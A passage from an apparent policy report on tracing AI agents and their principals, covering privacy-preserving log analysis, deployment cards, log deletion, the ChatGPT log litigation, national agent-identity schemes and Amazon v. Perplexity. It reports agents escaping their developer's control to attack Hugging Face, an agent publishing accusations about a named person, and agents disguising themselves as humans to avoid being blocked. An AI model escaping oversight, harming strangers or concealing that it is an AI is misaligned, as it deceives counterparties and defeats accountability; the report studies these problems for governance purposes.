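At the highest setting, Urania produced about 300 groups instead of 3,700. An AI judge still preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it rated both versions below 1.4 out of 5 on average.

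Urania resisted planted conversations better than Clio did. In Annamalai and colleagues' tests at *ε* = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At *ε* = 50 the attacker did much better, and with one family of models all of its confident answers were correct.

Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately. If the traveller's agent appears in 100 records, an *ε* of 0.1 for each record becomes an *ε* of 10 for the traveller, and the limit rises from 11% to a factor of 22,000. A useful guarantee for agents would have to cover all of a principal's records together.

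Google has nevertheless begun to use the method on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to users' conversations about making and editing images. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that starts from the questions analysts want to answer. It produces a table of artificial records that keeps the statistical relationships between categories, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. A regulator could use such a table to see which kinds of agent exceeded their spending limits on which kinds of purchase.

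On one public dataset, SHIP answered questions with definite answers correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. It still has difficulty with questions about long conversations that move from topic to topic. That could be a serious weakness in analyzing agents' records, where the order of steps often matters.

### Model deployment cards

Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards", reports on how their models behave in use. Companies already publish model cards, but these rely mainly on tests run before release and can miss rare behaviour.

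The new cards would cover use by customers and use inside the company. For customers' use, they might report misuse, incidents passed to the police, attempts to bypass safeguards, and how often models oversell or cheat. For internal use, they might report agents' attempts to escape or collude and how many employees have access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Hadfield and colleagues suggest publishing the cards every quarter, with some figures reserved for auditors or regulators. Because developers already have most of the data, they think one company could start voluntarily and put pressure on the others.

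In the flight case, a card might show that the provider's agents often ignored users' wishes about price. This would support the traveller's account but wouldn't prove what happened in this booking. After the attack on Hugging Face, a card could have disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped, but perhaps only months later and without identifying the victim.

The figures would also depend on how each company defined and looked for misconduct. A company that searched harder for escape attempts would probably report more of them and look worse than a careless competitor. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify common definitions or methods. A tool like Clio could estimate how often agents oversell, and an auditor with access to a sample of the records could check the estimate.

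### Deleting what a log can't remove

Companies can't leak or hand over records they have deleted, so a time limit on storage protects users even if every other safeguard fails. But an investigator may need a record long after the event. Sato recommends keeping signed summaries of agents' sessions for at least 12 months, and would not let any agent, application or user alter or delete them. These summaries omit most of the detail but include a readable description of what the agent was trying to do.

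Such rules can conflict with the right to erasure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can require a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances. Exceptions include data that the law requires the company to keep and data needed for legal claims.

If a transparency log contains the traveller's request, deleting the request leaves an entry that no longer matches its hash. If the log contains only a salted hash, the company can delete the text and the salt from its own storage. The Merkle tree still verifies because it is calculated only from hashes, and without the salt nobody can test guesses about the text against the hash. Alternatively, the company can encrypt each record with a separate key and destroy that key, which also makes any encrypted backups of the record unreadable.

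Both methods leave the time of the entry and the signer's name in place. These might count as personal data if someone could still connect them to the traveller. The agency and the airline also still have their copies after the traveller's agent provider deletes its own.

Deletion can hurt the person who asks for it. If the traveller deletes the conversation and then demands a refund, the hash proves that a request existed, but not that it contained the word "cheap", unless the traveller kept a copy of the text and the salt. Someone who used an agent to commit fraud might also request deletion to destroy the evidence before the victim complains.

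### The ChatGPT logs

A copyright case shows how a court can override a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI's logs of ChatGPT conversations as evidence, although the users were not parties to the case.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything and asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. On 13 May, after OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so, she ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

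Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A court could apply the same reasoning to agents' records, since someone who has misused an agent has a motive to delete its history.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Users elsewhere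 therefore couldn't be sure that chats they had deleted that summer were gone.

The publishers also sought older conversations that OpenAI still had. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that they first asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample, arguing that 99.99% of it had nothing to do with the case, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant chats.

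The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI hadn't shown a risk to users' privacy, because OpenAI would remove identifying details and a court order restricted use of the data (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

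OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld Wang's decision to reject this in January 2026. A narrower search would have exposed fewer users, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to find the evidence. They later accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its logs and of destroying evidence, and asked for sanctions in July 2026 (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). As a compromise in such disputes, an independent expert could run a search that both sides had agreed on.

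People could find new uses for agents' records in the same way. A log that a provider keeps to settle refund claims might also interest the traveller's employer or their spouse's divorce lawyer. Hash-only entries wouldn't prevent this, because a court could order the provider to hand over the stored text. If the provider encrypted the text so that only an outside auditor could read it, the court would have to go to the auditor, who could search for the relevant records without giving the rest to either side.

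## What governments have adopted or proposed

The rules for opening an auditor's or registry's records depend on the country, and few countries have rules written for agents. China has published national standards and started issuing identity codes. Estonia is designing a system, and the United States is gathering advice for organisations that run agents. The EU requires logging for high-risk AI in general. These measures differ in who issues the identifier, whether it is mandatory, who can link it to a principal, and what officials may look up.

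### China's identity codes

On 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China presented GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents from different companies should identify themselves and work together. The part on identity codes, *GB/Z 185.2-2026*, dates from 22 May. The table follows the list in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

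| Part | Subject | What it would cover in the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | How users, agents, identity services and outside tools fit together |
| 2 | Identity code | The code that the traveller's agent carries |
| 3 | Identity management | How that agent registers and proves that the code is its own |
| 4 | Agent description | What the agency's agent declares it can do |
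| 5 | Agent discovery | How the traveller's agent finds the agency's agent |
| 6 | Agent interaction | Whether agents deal with one another in pairs, in groups or both |
| 7 | Tool invocation | How the airline's agent uses the seat database |

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the codes work. An "identity registration service provider" verifies an agent, creates its account, and issues its code and credentials. When the traveller's agent contacts the agency's agent, they must first authenticate each other. Each then uses the other's credentials to decide what to allow it to do. The standards also provide for suspending, reactivating and revoking an agent's identity.

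The ministry says each code belongs to exactly one agent, but "agent" could mean a product or a single session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese committee developing the standards was working on identifiers for both the software package and the running instance.

By late July, providers had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), which cites the state broadcaster CCTV. A popular travel app could start that many sessions in minutes, so each code probably identifies a product or a long-running agent. If so, a court would still need the company's own records to find the session in which the word "cheap" was dropped.

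The series is voluntary for now. Its "GB/Z" label marks it as guidance, unlike the "GB" label used for mandatory Chinese standards. The Standardization Administration plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory once pilot organisations have tested them, but SESEC gives no date. A trial of the protocol for connecting agents had already begun in December 2025 with 27 approved organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, according to Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a code.

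None of the seven parts covers what agents must record when they make a deal. The Standardization Administration plans further standards on auditing agents and on trade between them, but it is unclear whether companies will have to follow these.

The ministry describes in detail how an agent gets an identity but hardly mentions the agent's principal. A court trying to identify the principal would probably start with the registration provider, which holds the agent's account. However, the ministry doesn't specify whether the provider checks who owns the agent or keeps the owner's name.

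In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). According to Bengio and colleagues, the Cyberspace Administration wants a central platform for looking up an agent's developer, deployment method, interfaces, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. This information describes the agent rather than its user. To identify an individual user, officials would need the registration provider's customer records or a separate scheme, such as the two-agency system that He and colleagues describe.

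A Chinese court might also have to find out which register to consult. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has opened its own agent identity network to outside users, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

### Estonia's plan for limited powers

On 17 June 2026 Estonia decided to develop "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or other organisations. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) presents the codes mainly as a way for users to avoid giving an agent all their rights, services and data. A user could allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a spending limit. An AI ID code would therefore have to work with a delegation like the traveller's token for one ticket of up to €300.

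Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that Estonia would be the first country to give AI agents official identities if it acted quickly. Five weeks later, China announced its first 2,000 identity codes for agents.

A related project, Aruait ("Reason Reserve"), has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the AI ID initiative deals with how a person or company gives an agent authority, while Aruait deals with how a public service checks that authority.

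Aruait treats retrieving information, taking an action and obtaining a signature separately, so permission to read a record wouldn't imply permission to change it. For example, if an agent applies for a building permit, the public service might let it look up the owner's property and submit the form, but still require the owner to sign.

As of 21 October 2026, the Information System Authority had not yet chosen a detailed architecture for the project or announced a date for consulting suppliers. It planned to test the checks on one service process and use the results to decide where a person needs to step in.

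In Estonia's project, the state is the party that users' agents deal with. An office that receives a permit application has to know who is applying, so a pseudonym would be of little use. Privacy depends more on whether offices can combine the data they receive. If someone's agent applies for a permit, a disability benefit and a school place, the three applications together reveal much more than each one does alone. The Information System Authority has adopted the principle that access to data must be limited to what is necessary and permitted. Whether offices can combine their records in practice will depend on the system's architecture.

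### American work on organisations' own agents

Most of the American measures concern agents that an organisation runs on its own systems. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper about applying existing identity standards to agents. It proposes a project to show how a company can tell its agents from its staff, limit what each agent may do and link it to a particular user. The company would also log each agent's actions under the agent's own identity and keep track of the prompts and data it received. NIST plans to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

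The possible examples are agents that help staff with everyday tasks, analyse security data or develop software. Booth and colleagues focused on uses inside organisations because these allow more control over the agents and the systems they reach. They left out agents from untrusted outside sources, although later stages might cover public-facing agents or those of individuals. Such a guide could help the booking agency find out which of its own agents had changed an order. It would help much less with the traveller's agent, and it would not have helped Shambaugh.

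The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST responsible for the project, has released a summary of them. The centre now takes comments continuously instead of setting deadlines, as its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the centre now uses in place of the concept paper's "AI".

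NIST has also published blog posts on the subject, one of which warns people against the now common practice of sharing their passwords with agents. If the traveller did this, the airline's log wouldn't show that an agent was involved. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October 2026, adds principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. Like the concept paper, these principles are not binding.

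The US intelligence community's call for agent IDs is also about internal systems. In August 2026 its chief information officer, Doug Cossa, said that government agencies had no common way to establish an agent's identity. He wanted one because agents need broad access to work independently, while security rules normally give users as little access as possible. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate and reports that Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in the autumn.

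### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The category includes many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure. An agent that books flights for a private traveller would normally fall outside it.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A national authority can obtain the provider's logs by giving reasons for its request. The Act doesn't create an identifier or registry for agents. If an employer's agent rejects a job applicant after consulting another company's agent, Article 12 doesn't require the two agents' logs to share a label that would let an investigator match them.

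These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

### The Singapore Consensus and the ITU

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including people from Huawei, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's AI Office. The consensus is a statement by experts and doesn't bind any government.

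One of its ten principles for managing agents is "traceable identity", which Bengio and colleagues define as being able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authority. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that are limited in scope and time and can't be passed on by the agent. A counterparty could then check whom it is dealing with, investigators could attribute actions afterwards, and someone could intervene if the agent malfunctioned.

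Bengio and colleagues divide the work among several companies. The developer of the AI model reports significant changes to it, and the developer of the agent builds the system that issues credentials. The organisation that deploys the agent renews or withdraws its credentials. The cloud company ties them to the computers where the agent is supposed to run, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues leave organisations to decide what should happen to a credential when an agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged off.

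This division of work is harder to apply to the flight. A separate principle, "auditability", makes whoever coordinates a group of agents responsible for keeping their records consistent, but nobody coordinated the agents of the traveller, the agency and the airline. The principle also allows "authorised parties" to reconstruct what agents did, but doesn't specify who may authorise them.

Singapore has given companies similar advice. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority has a framework for AI agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, the framework extends identity management to agents so that organisations can track what each one does and who is accountable for it.

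International standards could spread one country's design to others. SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will propose its agent protocols to international bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Yicai reports that an English translation of the Chinese standards is public, that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and that China plans to promote the standards in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

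The ITU's standards are voluntary unless a country makes them part of its own rules. But trust between agents depends on both sides accepting the same credentials. A country that wanted its companies' agents to trade abroad might therefore adopt a common standard without much debate about privacy. If that standard gave each agent one permanent code, companies in every participating country could use the code to match their records.

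### Who can look up a principal, and who counts the lookups

| Measure | Who issues the identifier | Is it compulsory? | Who could connect an agent to its principal | Limits on official access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/Z 185-2026 | Registration providers | Not yet | Probably the registration provider | The ministry's explanation mentions none |
| Estonia's AI ID codes and Aruait | Undecided | Undecided | The public service that the agent contacts | Only necessary and permitted uses of data |
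| NIST's project | Each organisation, for its own agents | No | The organisation | Existing law on searches and court orders |
| US intelligence agencies' plan | The government, for its own agents | Undecided | The government | Not applicable, since the agents are its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Nobody | Logging only, from December 2027 | The companies that keep the logs | An authority must give reasons |
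| Singapore Consensus | Systems that agent developers build | No | Depends on the system | "Authorised parties", not defined |

Neither the Chinese ministry's explanation nor Estonia's plan for Aruait provides for publishing how often officials look up the person behind an agent. The omission matters more in China, which has already issued codes, than in Estonia, where the project can still add such a count. Estonians can already see online which public bodies have looked at some of the data held about them. A similar service for agents would show people the searches that affected them, but the public would also need totals to notice if searches were becoming routine.

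NIST's project gives the government no special access. Police who want a company's agent logs have to use the same legal powers they would use to get its email, and the public learns how many requests police make only if the company or a court publishes the number.

The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to send the European Commission yearly reports on police use of live face recognition in public places, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The Act has no equivalent rule for authorities' requests to see AI systems' logs, though the face recognition rule is a useful precedent for one.

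American wiretap rules offer a more detailed model. Each year, the federal courts publish the number of wiretap orders judges approved, the average number of people each order affected, and the number of arrests that followed. The government must also normally notify the people named in an order after the wiretap ends. China's two-agency system doesn't require this.

A count of orders alone could mislead, because a single order can identify many people. If a registry reported 300 orders in a year, one of them might have identified all 40,000 people whose agents had bought a certain book. A useful report would also include the number of people identified, how many requests the courts refused, and which authorities made the requests. The public ledger that Frankle, Park and colleagues proposed could supply some of these totals.

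If the government's own AI agents carried identifiers of the kind Cossa wants, an inspector could tell which agency's agent had searched a registry 10,000 times overnight. The registry would have to log the searches, and intelligence agencies would probably keep the results secret unless a law required them to publish totals.

### When an agent's ID becomes a means of control

A system for tracing agents can also be used to watch and control their users. An online essay, *Critique and Extension of the “IDs for AI Systems” proposal*, raises this objection to *IDs for AI Systems*, the proposal to give every instance an ID. The essay argues that an organisation that issued IDs only to safe agents would have to check each agent's model, stored knowledge and task. Checking a personal agent would mean seeing information about the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Some countries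 could restrain such an organisation through public oversight, but the essay estimates that 93% of people live outside liberal democracies.

Safety certificates and other details are optional additions to Chan and colleagues' identifier, so the proposal doesn't require anything so intrusive. A registry could record that a person has an agent without recording what the agent does. But the essay's argument is stronger against a scheme in which officials must approve each agent before it can run, because an official can't assess an agent's instructions without reading them.

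A government can also use an identifier to control people without reading anything. If China makes its identity codes mandatory and agents have to authenticate before every interaction, revoking a code would shut an agent out of every service that follows the standard. Someone whose agent handled their banking, shopping and official paperwork could lose convenient access to all three at once. The ministry provides for suspension and revocation but doesn't explain who may order them, on what grounds, or how anyone could appeal. Providers need revocation to stop agents that defraud people, but it would also work against the agent of a journalist who had annoyed an official.

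The Chinese system may cover everyone's agents, not only companies'. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that CCTV described the system's aim as a unified identity management framework for all AI agents. Each agent also appears to have the same code everywhere, so its user would lack the protection of Hadfield and colleagues' pairwise pseudonyms.

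The essay proposes requiring IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments, because institutions have much more power than individuals. A personal agent would show a user ID, as on social media, and perhaps the version of its model. Authorities could obtain the user's personal data only with a court order after a crime.

This would work well for the flight. The agency's and the airline's agents would have full IDs, while the traveller would remain an ordinary customer. It would have worked badly for Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun already had a GitHub user ID that didn't reveal the operator. It is also hard to separate personal agents from business agents. A freelancer may use one agent for both clients and family, and one person with a hundred agents can cause as much trouble as a company.

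### Victims who don't know whom to sue

Some people harmed by AI agents have no recourse if the agents can't be traced. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises NIST's guidance on AI safety for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The narrow scope of NIST's identity project supports this concern, because a company that follows the planned guide will be able to explain what its own agents did, but this helps only victims who already know which company to ask.

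The need for an identifier depends on how the victim encountered the agent. The traveller knows the agent provider, the agency and probably the airline, and can make a claim against any of them without a registry. Shambaugh had no contract with anyone responsible for the agent, and Hugging Face had to report its break-in without a suspect. The case for compulsory identification is therefore strongest for agents that can seriously harm strangers. It is much weaker for an agent that buys groceries, because the shop has been paid and knows the delivery address.

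Even a rule limited to harmful acts can expose people who have done nothing wrong. If a government had required every agent that publishes accusations about a named person to be traceable, Shambaugh could have asked a court for the operator's name. But an official accused of taking bribes could also ask for the name of a whistleblower who had used an agent to publish the evidence. The rule would protect the whistleblower only if a court could refuse the official's request.

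Victims can sometimes receive compensation without learning who harmed them. EU countries have funds, usually financed by motor insurers, that compensate people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could have paid Hugging Face's costs before anyone knew the agents were OpenAI's, but it could not have made MJ Rathbun's operator take down the post.

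## Agents that do not identify themselves

How often victims would need such a fund depends on how many agents can be traced. The most careful count is in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which studied 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. These were chosen from 95 candidates because they could work with little supervision, required no programming skills to set up, and had either many users or an important developer. Twelve of the 30 were chat assistants, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

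| What the public documents show | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The agent signs its web requests | 1 |
| The developer publishes a stable user agent and internet addresses, so sites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| The agent uses a user agent like the Chrome browser's and a home or local internet address | 6 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

The only agent that signed was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried out demos but didn't test what the agents send to websites, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers have documented. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

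The index also gives every product the same weight, however much traffic it sends. In October 2026, Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests recorded by HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, on the sites it protects. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that Meta's Muse alone sent 59%, a month after its launch. ChatGPT Agent sent 15.9%, and two browser tools for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, together sent 14%.

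Meta has begun to sign some of Muse's requests with Web Bot Auth, without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, another bot-detection company, noticed signatures dating from about 12 October. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Segura saw them on only a "relatively small number" of requests and gave no percentage. Google also signs only some of its agent's requests, and advises sites to treat signatures as a supplement to checking internet addresses (Rijo calls this the company's default).

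None of these companies has published the share of all agent traffic that is signed, but HUMAN's figures allow a rough estimate. If OpenAI still signs everything ChatGPT Agent sends, at least 16% of the agent requests HUMAN recorded in October were signed. If Meta signed all of Muse's requests too, the share would be about 75%.

Signatures also work only if websites check them. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has a financial interest in showing that websites are poorly protected.

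HUMAN can't count agents that it mistakes for people. Tom Loosemore, who runs a small website that tells British residents when their rubbish will be collected, tested how easily this could happen. He writes in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (2026) that in September a friend's Muse agent used the site as a person would, without declaring itself. In October, he found that he could recognise Muse's browser only after it ran the page's code and began to click and type (*How Agents Show Up*, 2026). But when Muse could choose, at least on this one site, it used the interface for software instead and gave its name as soon as the site asked.

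### Why agents go unidentified

Some developers seem not to have got round to making their agents identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement for 16 of the 30 agents about how they access websites or treat sites' rules for bots. Business platforms generally leave their customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The signing standard is also unfinished, although the IETF working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026. Developers' neglect is fairly easy to fix, because a cloud company can sign for every agent it hosts, as Amazon's service does.

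Other developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because sites may block them or charge them for access. Sites were blocking agents at rising rates in May 2026, according to PPC Land, and some sites charge bots. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". In *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense*, the security company Arkose Labs describes asking Meta's Muse why it didn't identify itself. One of Muse's three reasons was that disclosure would get it blocked, though a model's answer is poor evidence of Meta's motives.

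The traveller could have the same incentive when booking the flight. If the airline charged agents €20 more per seat, the traveller would save money by using an agent that looked like a person. But the airline's log would then show an ordinary customer choosing a non-cancellable business-class ticket, which would weaken the traveller's claim for a refund.

Better incentives won't persuade criminals to identify their agents, because they have the most to lose from it. Some run bots that pose as well-known AI agents, and security systems struggle to tell them apart, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Others hide behind a stolen account or a nominal owner, someone who lends their name to an agent that another person controls. Tracing the agent then leads to the wrong person. This may still help, because the theft victim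 may know when they lost control of the account, and the police can question the nominal owner. But a court shouldn't treat a name in a registry as proof of who was instructing the agent.

An agent may also have no clear owner. An employee might set one up and then leave the company, or a firm might close while its agent keeps running on a rented server. An owner may also not know what its agents are doing, as happened to OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face. In such cases the best lead is often the account that pays for the computing power, and closing it may also stop the agent.

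### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit in the United States has tested whether a company can bar a customer's agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

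Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its Comet assistant as a human user. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. She relied on a 2016 case about Facebook in which, according to Jones Day (2026), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that a platform could shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

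The Ninth Circuit overturned Chesney's order on 4 August, for reasons set out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

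They were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). It had sent the lawsuit back to the district court for further proceedings.

The judges ruled only on "access" under the anti-hacking laws and did not decide whether an agent must announce itself. They noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users.

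Amazon used its terms against Meta's Muse in September. It couldn't use robots.txt, the file that lists where bots may go on a website, because Muse had no user agent to name there, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026). A court might see Muse differently from Comet because Muse's browser runs in the cloud, so its requests to Amazon don't come from the user's own computer.

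Amazon knew which customer Comet's assistant was acting for because the assistant used that customer's account, but it couldn't easily tell whether the customer or the software was clicking. Shambaugh, by contrast, knew he was dealing with an agent but not whose it was. Loosemore quotes a group of large banks whose first principle for trade through agents is that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an agent is helping with it and on whose behalf.

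Perplexity compares its software to a human assistant, whom a shopper can send to a shop without telling the shopkeeper. Cloudflare replies that agents work around the clock and in parallel, and put up with inconvenience that no person would, while sites have planned their capacity and income around human limits (Rijo). Both points are fair. It is harder to decide what a site may do once it knows a visitor is an agent. If the law required agents to identify themselves but let sites refuse them for any reason, Amazon could decide which assistants its customers may use. Letting agents stay hidden, though, would prevent sites from applying even reasonable rules to them.

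### Agents that nobody else controls

A government can require Meta and OpenAI to register their agents, because it can fine them. It has far less power over agents that people run themselves. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer then can't see what the model does or switch it off. Agent software can be just as hard to control. If a law made OpenClaw's developers add a registration check, a user could delete the check or keep an older version. Seven of the 30 products in the index publish their agent software's code. Loosemore ran OpenClaw with four different models in turn.

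How much outsiders can learn depends on which parts of the agent its principal runs.

| How the agent runs | Who else may have records that lead to the principal |
|---|---|
| On the agent provider's servers | The provider |
| On a home computer, with a model that a company hosts | The company that hosts the model |
| On a rented server, with an open-weight model | The cloud company |
| On a home computer, with an open-weight model | Only the internet provider and the agent's counterparties |

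If MJ Rathbun's operator had run an open-weight model on the same computer, no model company would have had even part of the record. Officials would have to inspect private computers to enforce registration in such cases, and they would still miss agents run from other countries. A universal register is therefore not feasible, but governments could still keep a register of large providers.

### Identification where an agent can do damage

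Even an agent on a home computer needs other people's services to do most things that matter. It can't pay by card without a card network, or rent a thousand chips without a cloud company. Many proposals, including Hadfield and colleagues' registry plan and *IDs for AI Systems*, therefore place the check at these services. The companies can refuse an agent that doesn't comply, so nobody has to find the unregistered agents first.

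Card networks have started to build such checks. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which the companies developed with Cloudflare in October 2025, use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth.

Checks at these points would also not affect most browsing. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout (Rijo). If only checkouts required identification, about 98 of every 100 requests could stay anonymous. A wider rule could cover logins, payments, new accounts, shopping carts and forms. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that those made up 8.9% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic that DataDome analysed.

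In the flight case, this would be enough. The traveller's agent could compare fares anonymously and identify itself when it bought the ticket.

Checking agents' identity at checkpoints such as banks would not have helped Shambaugh, because an agent can publish an insulting post without a bank account. It also would not stop an intruder who breaks into a company's servers, because the intruder would not go through a checkpoint. A government could require the same checks at websites that publish what agents write, but whistleblowers who used agents would then lose their anonymity too.

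### The EFF's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks authentication standards could close the open web. It also supported Perplexity in court with its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three others joined.

Noble (2026), writing for the EFF in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, accepts that bots can overload websites and calls protection against this a positive goal. But she worries that a site that can identify every bot can also admit only those on an approved list, and so could shut out competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. Archivists, researchers and start-ups might be unable to afford fees that large companies could pay. Journalists who collect public data to investigate discrimination would need permission from the companies they were investigating.

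Some participants in the standards work share this concern. According to slides for a November 2025 session of the IETF working group, sites will block their "opponents"; one example was the social network X and a group that monitors hate speech. The slides also included a warning that some sites feed false data to unwanted visitors. One speaker at the meeting expected the overall effect on the web to be negative (meeting notes, IETF 2025).

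Supporters argue that identification can help agents gain access to sites, as well as help sites block them. At the same meeting, Martin Thomson said the aim was to let sites offer better service to bots with a good reputation. The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, also lists protection against impostors as a goal and includes web archivers among the intended users. It commits the group to considering the burden on bots and websites and to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". Cloudflare argues that once most of a site's traffic comes from agents, the site can't simply block them, so it needs ways to recognise the agents' users and hold them accountable.

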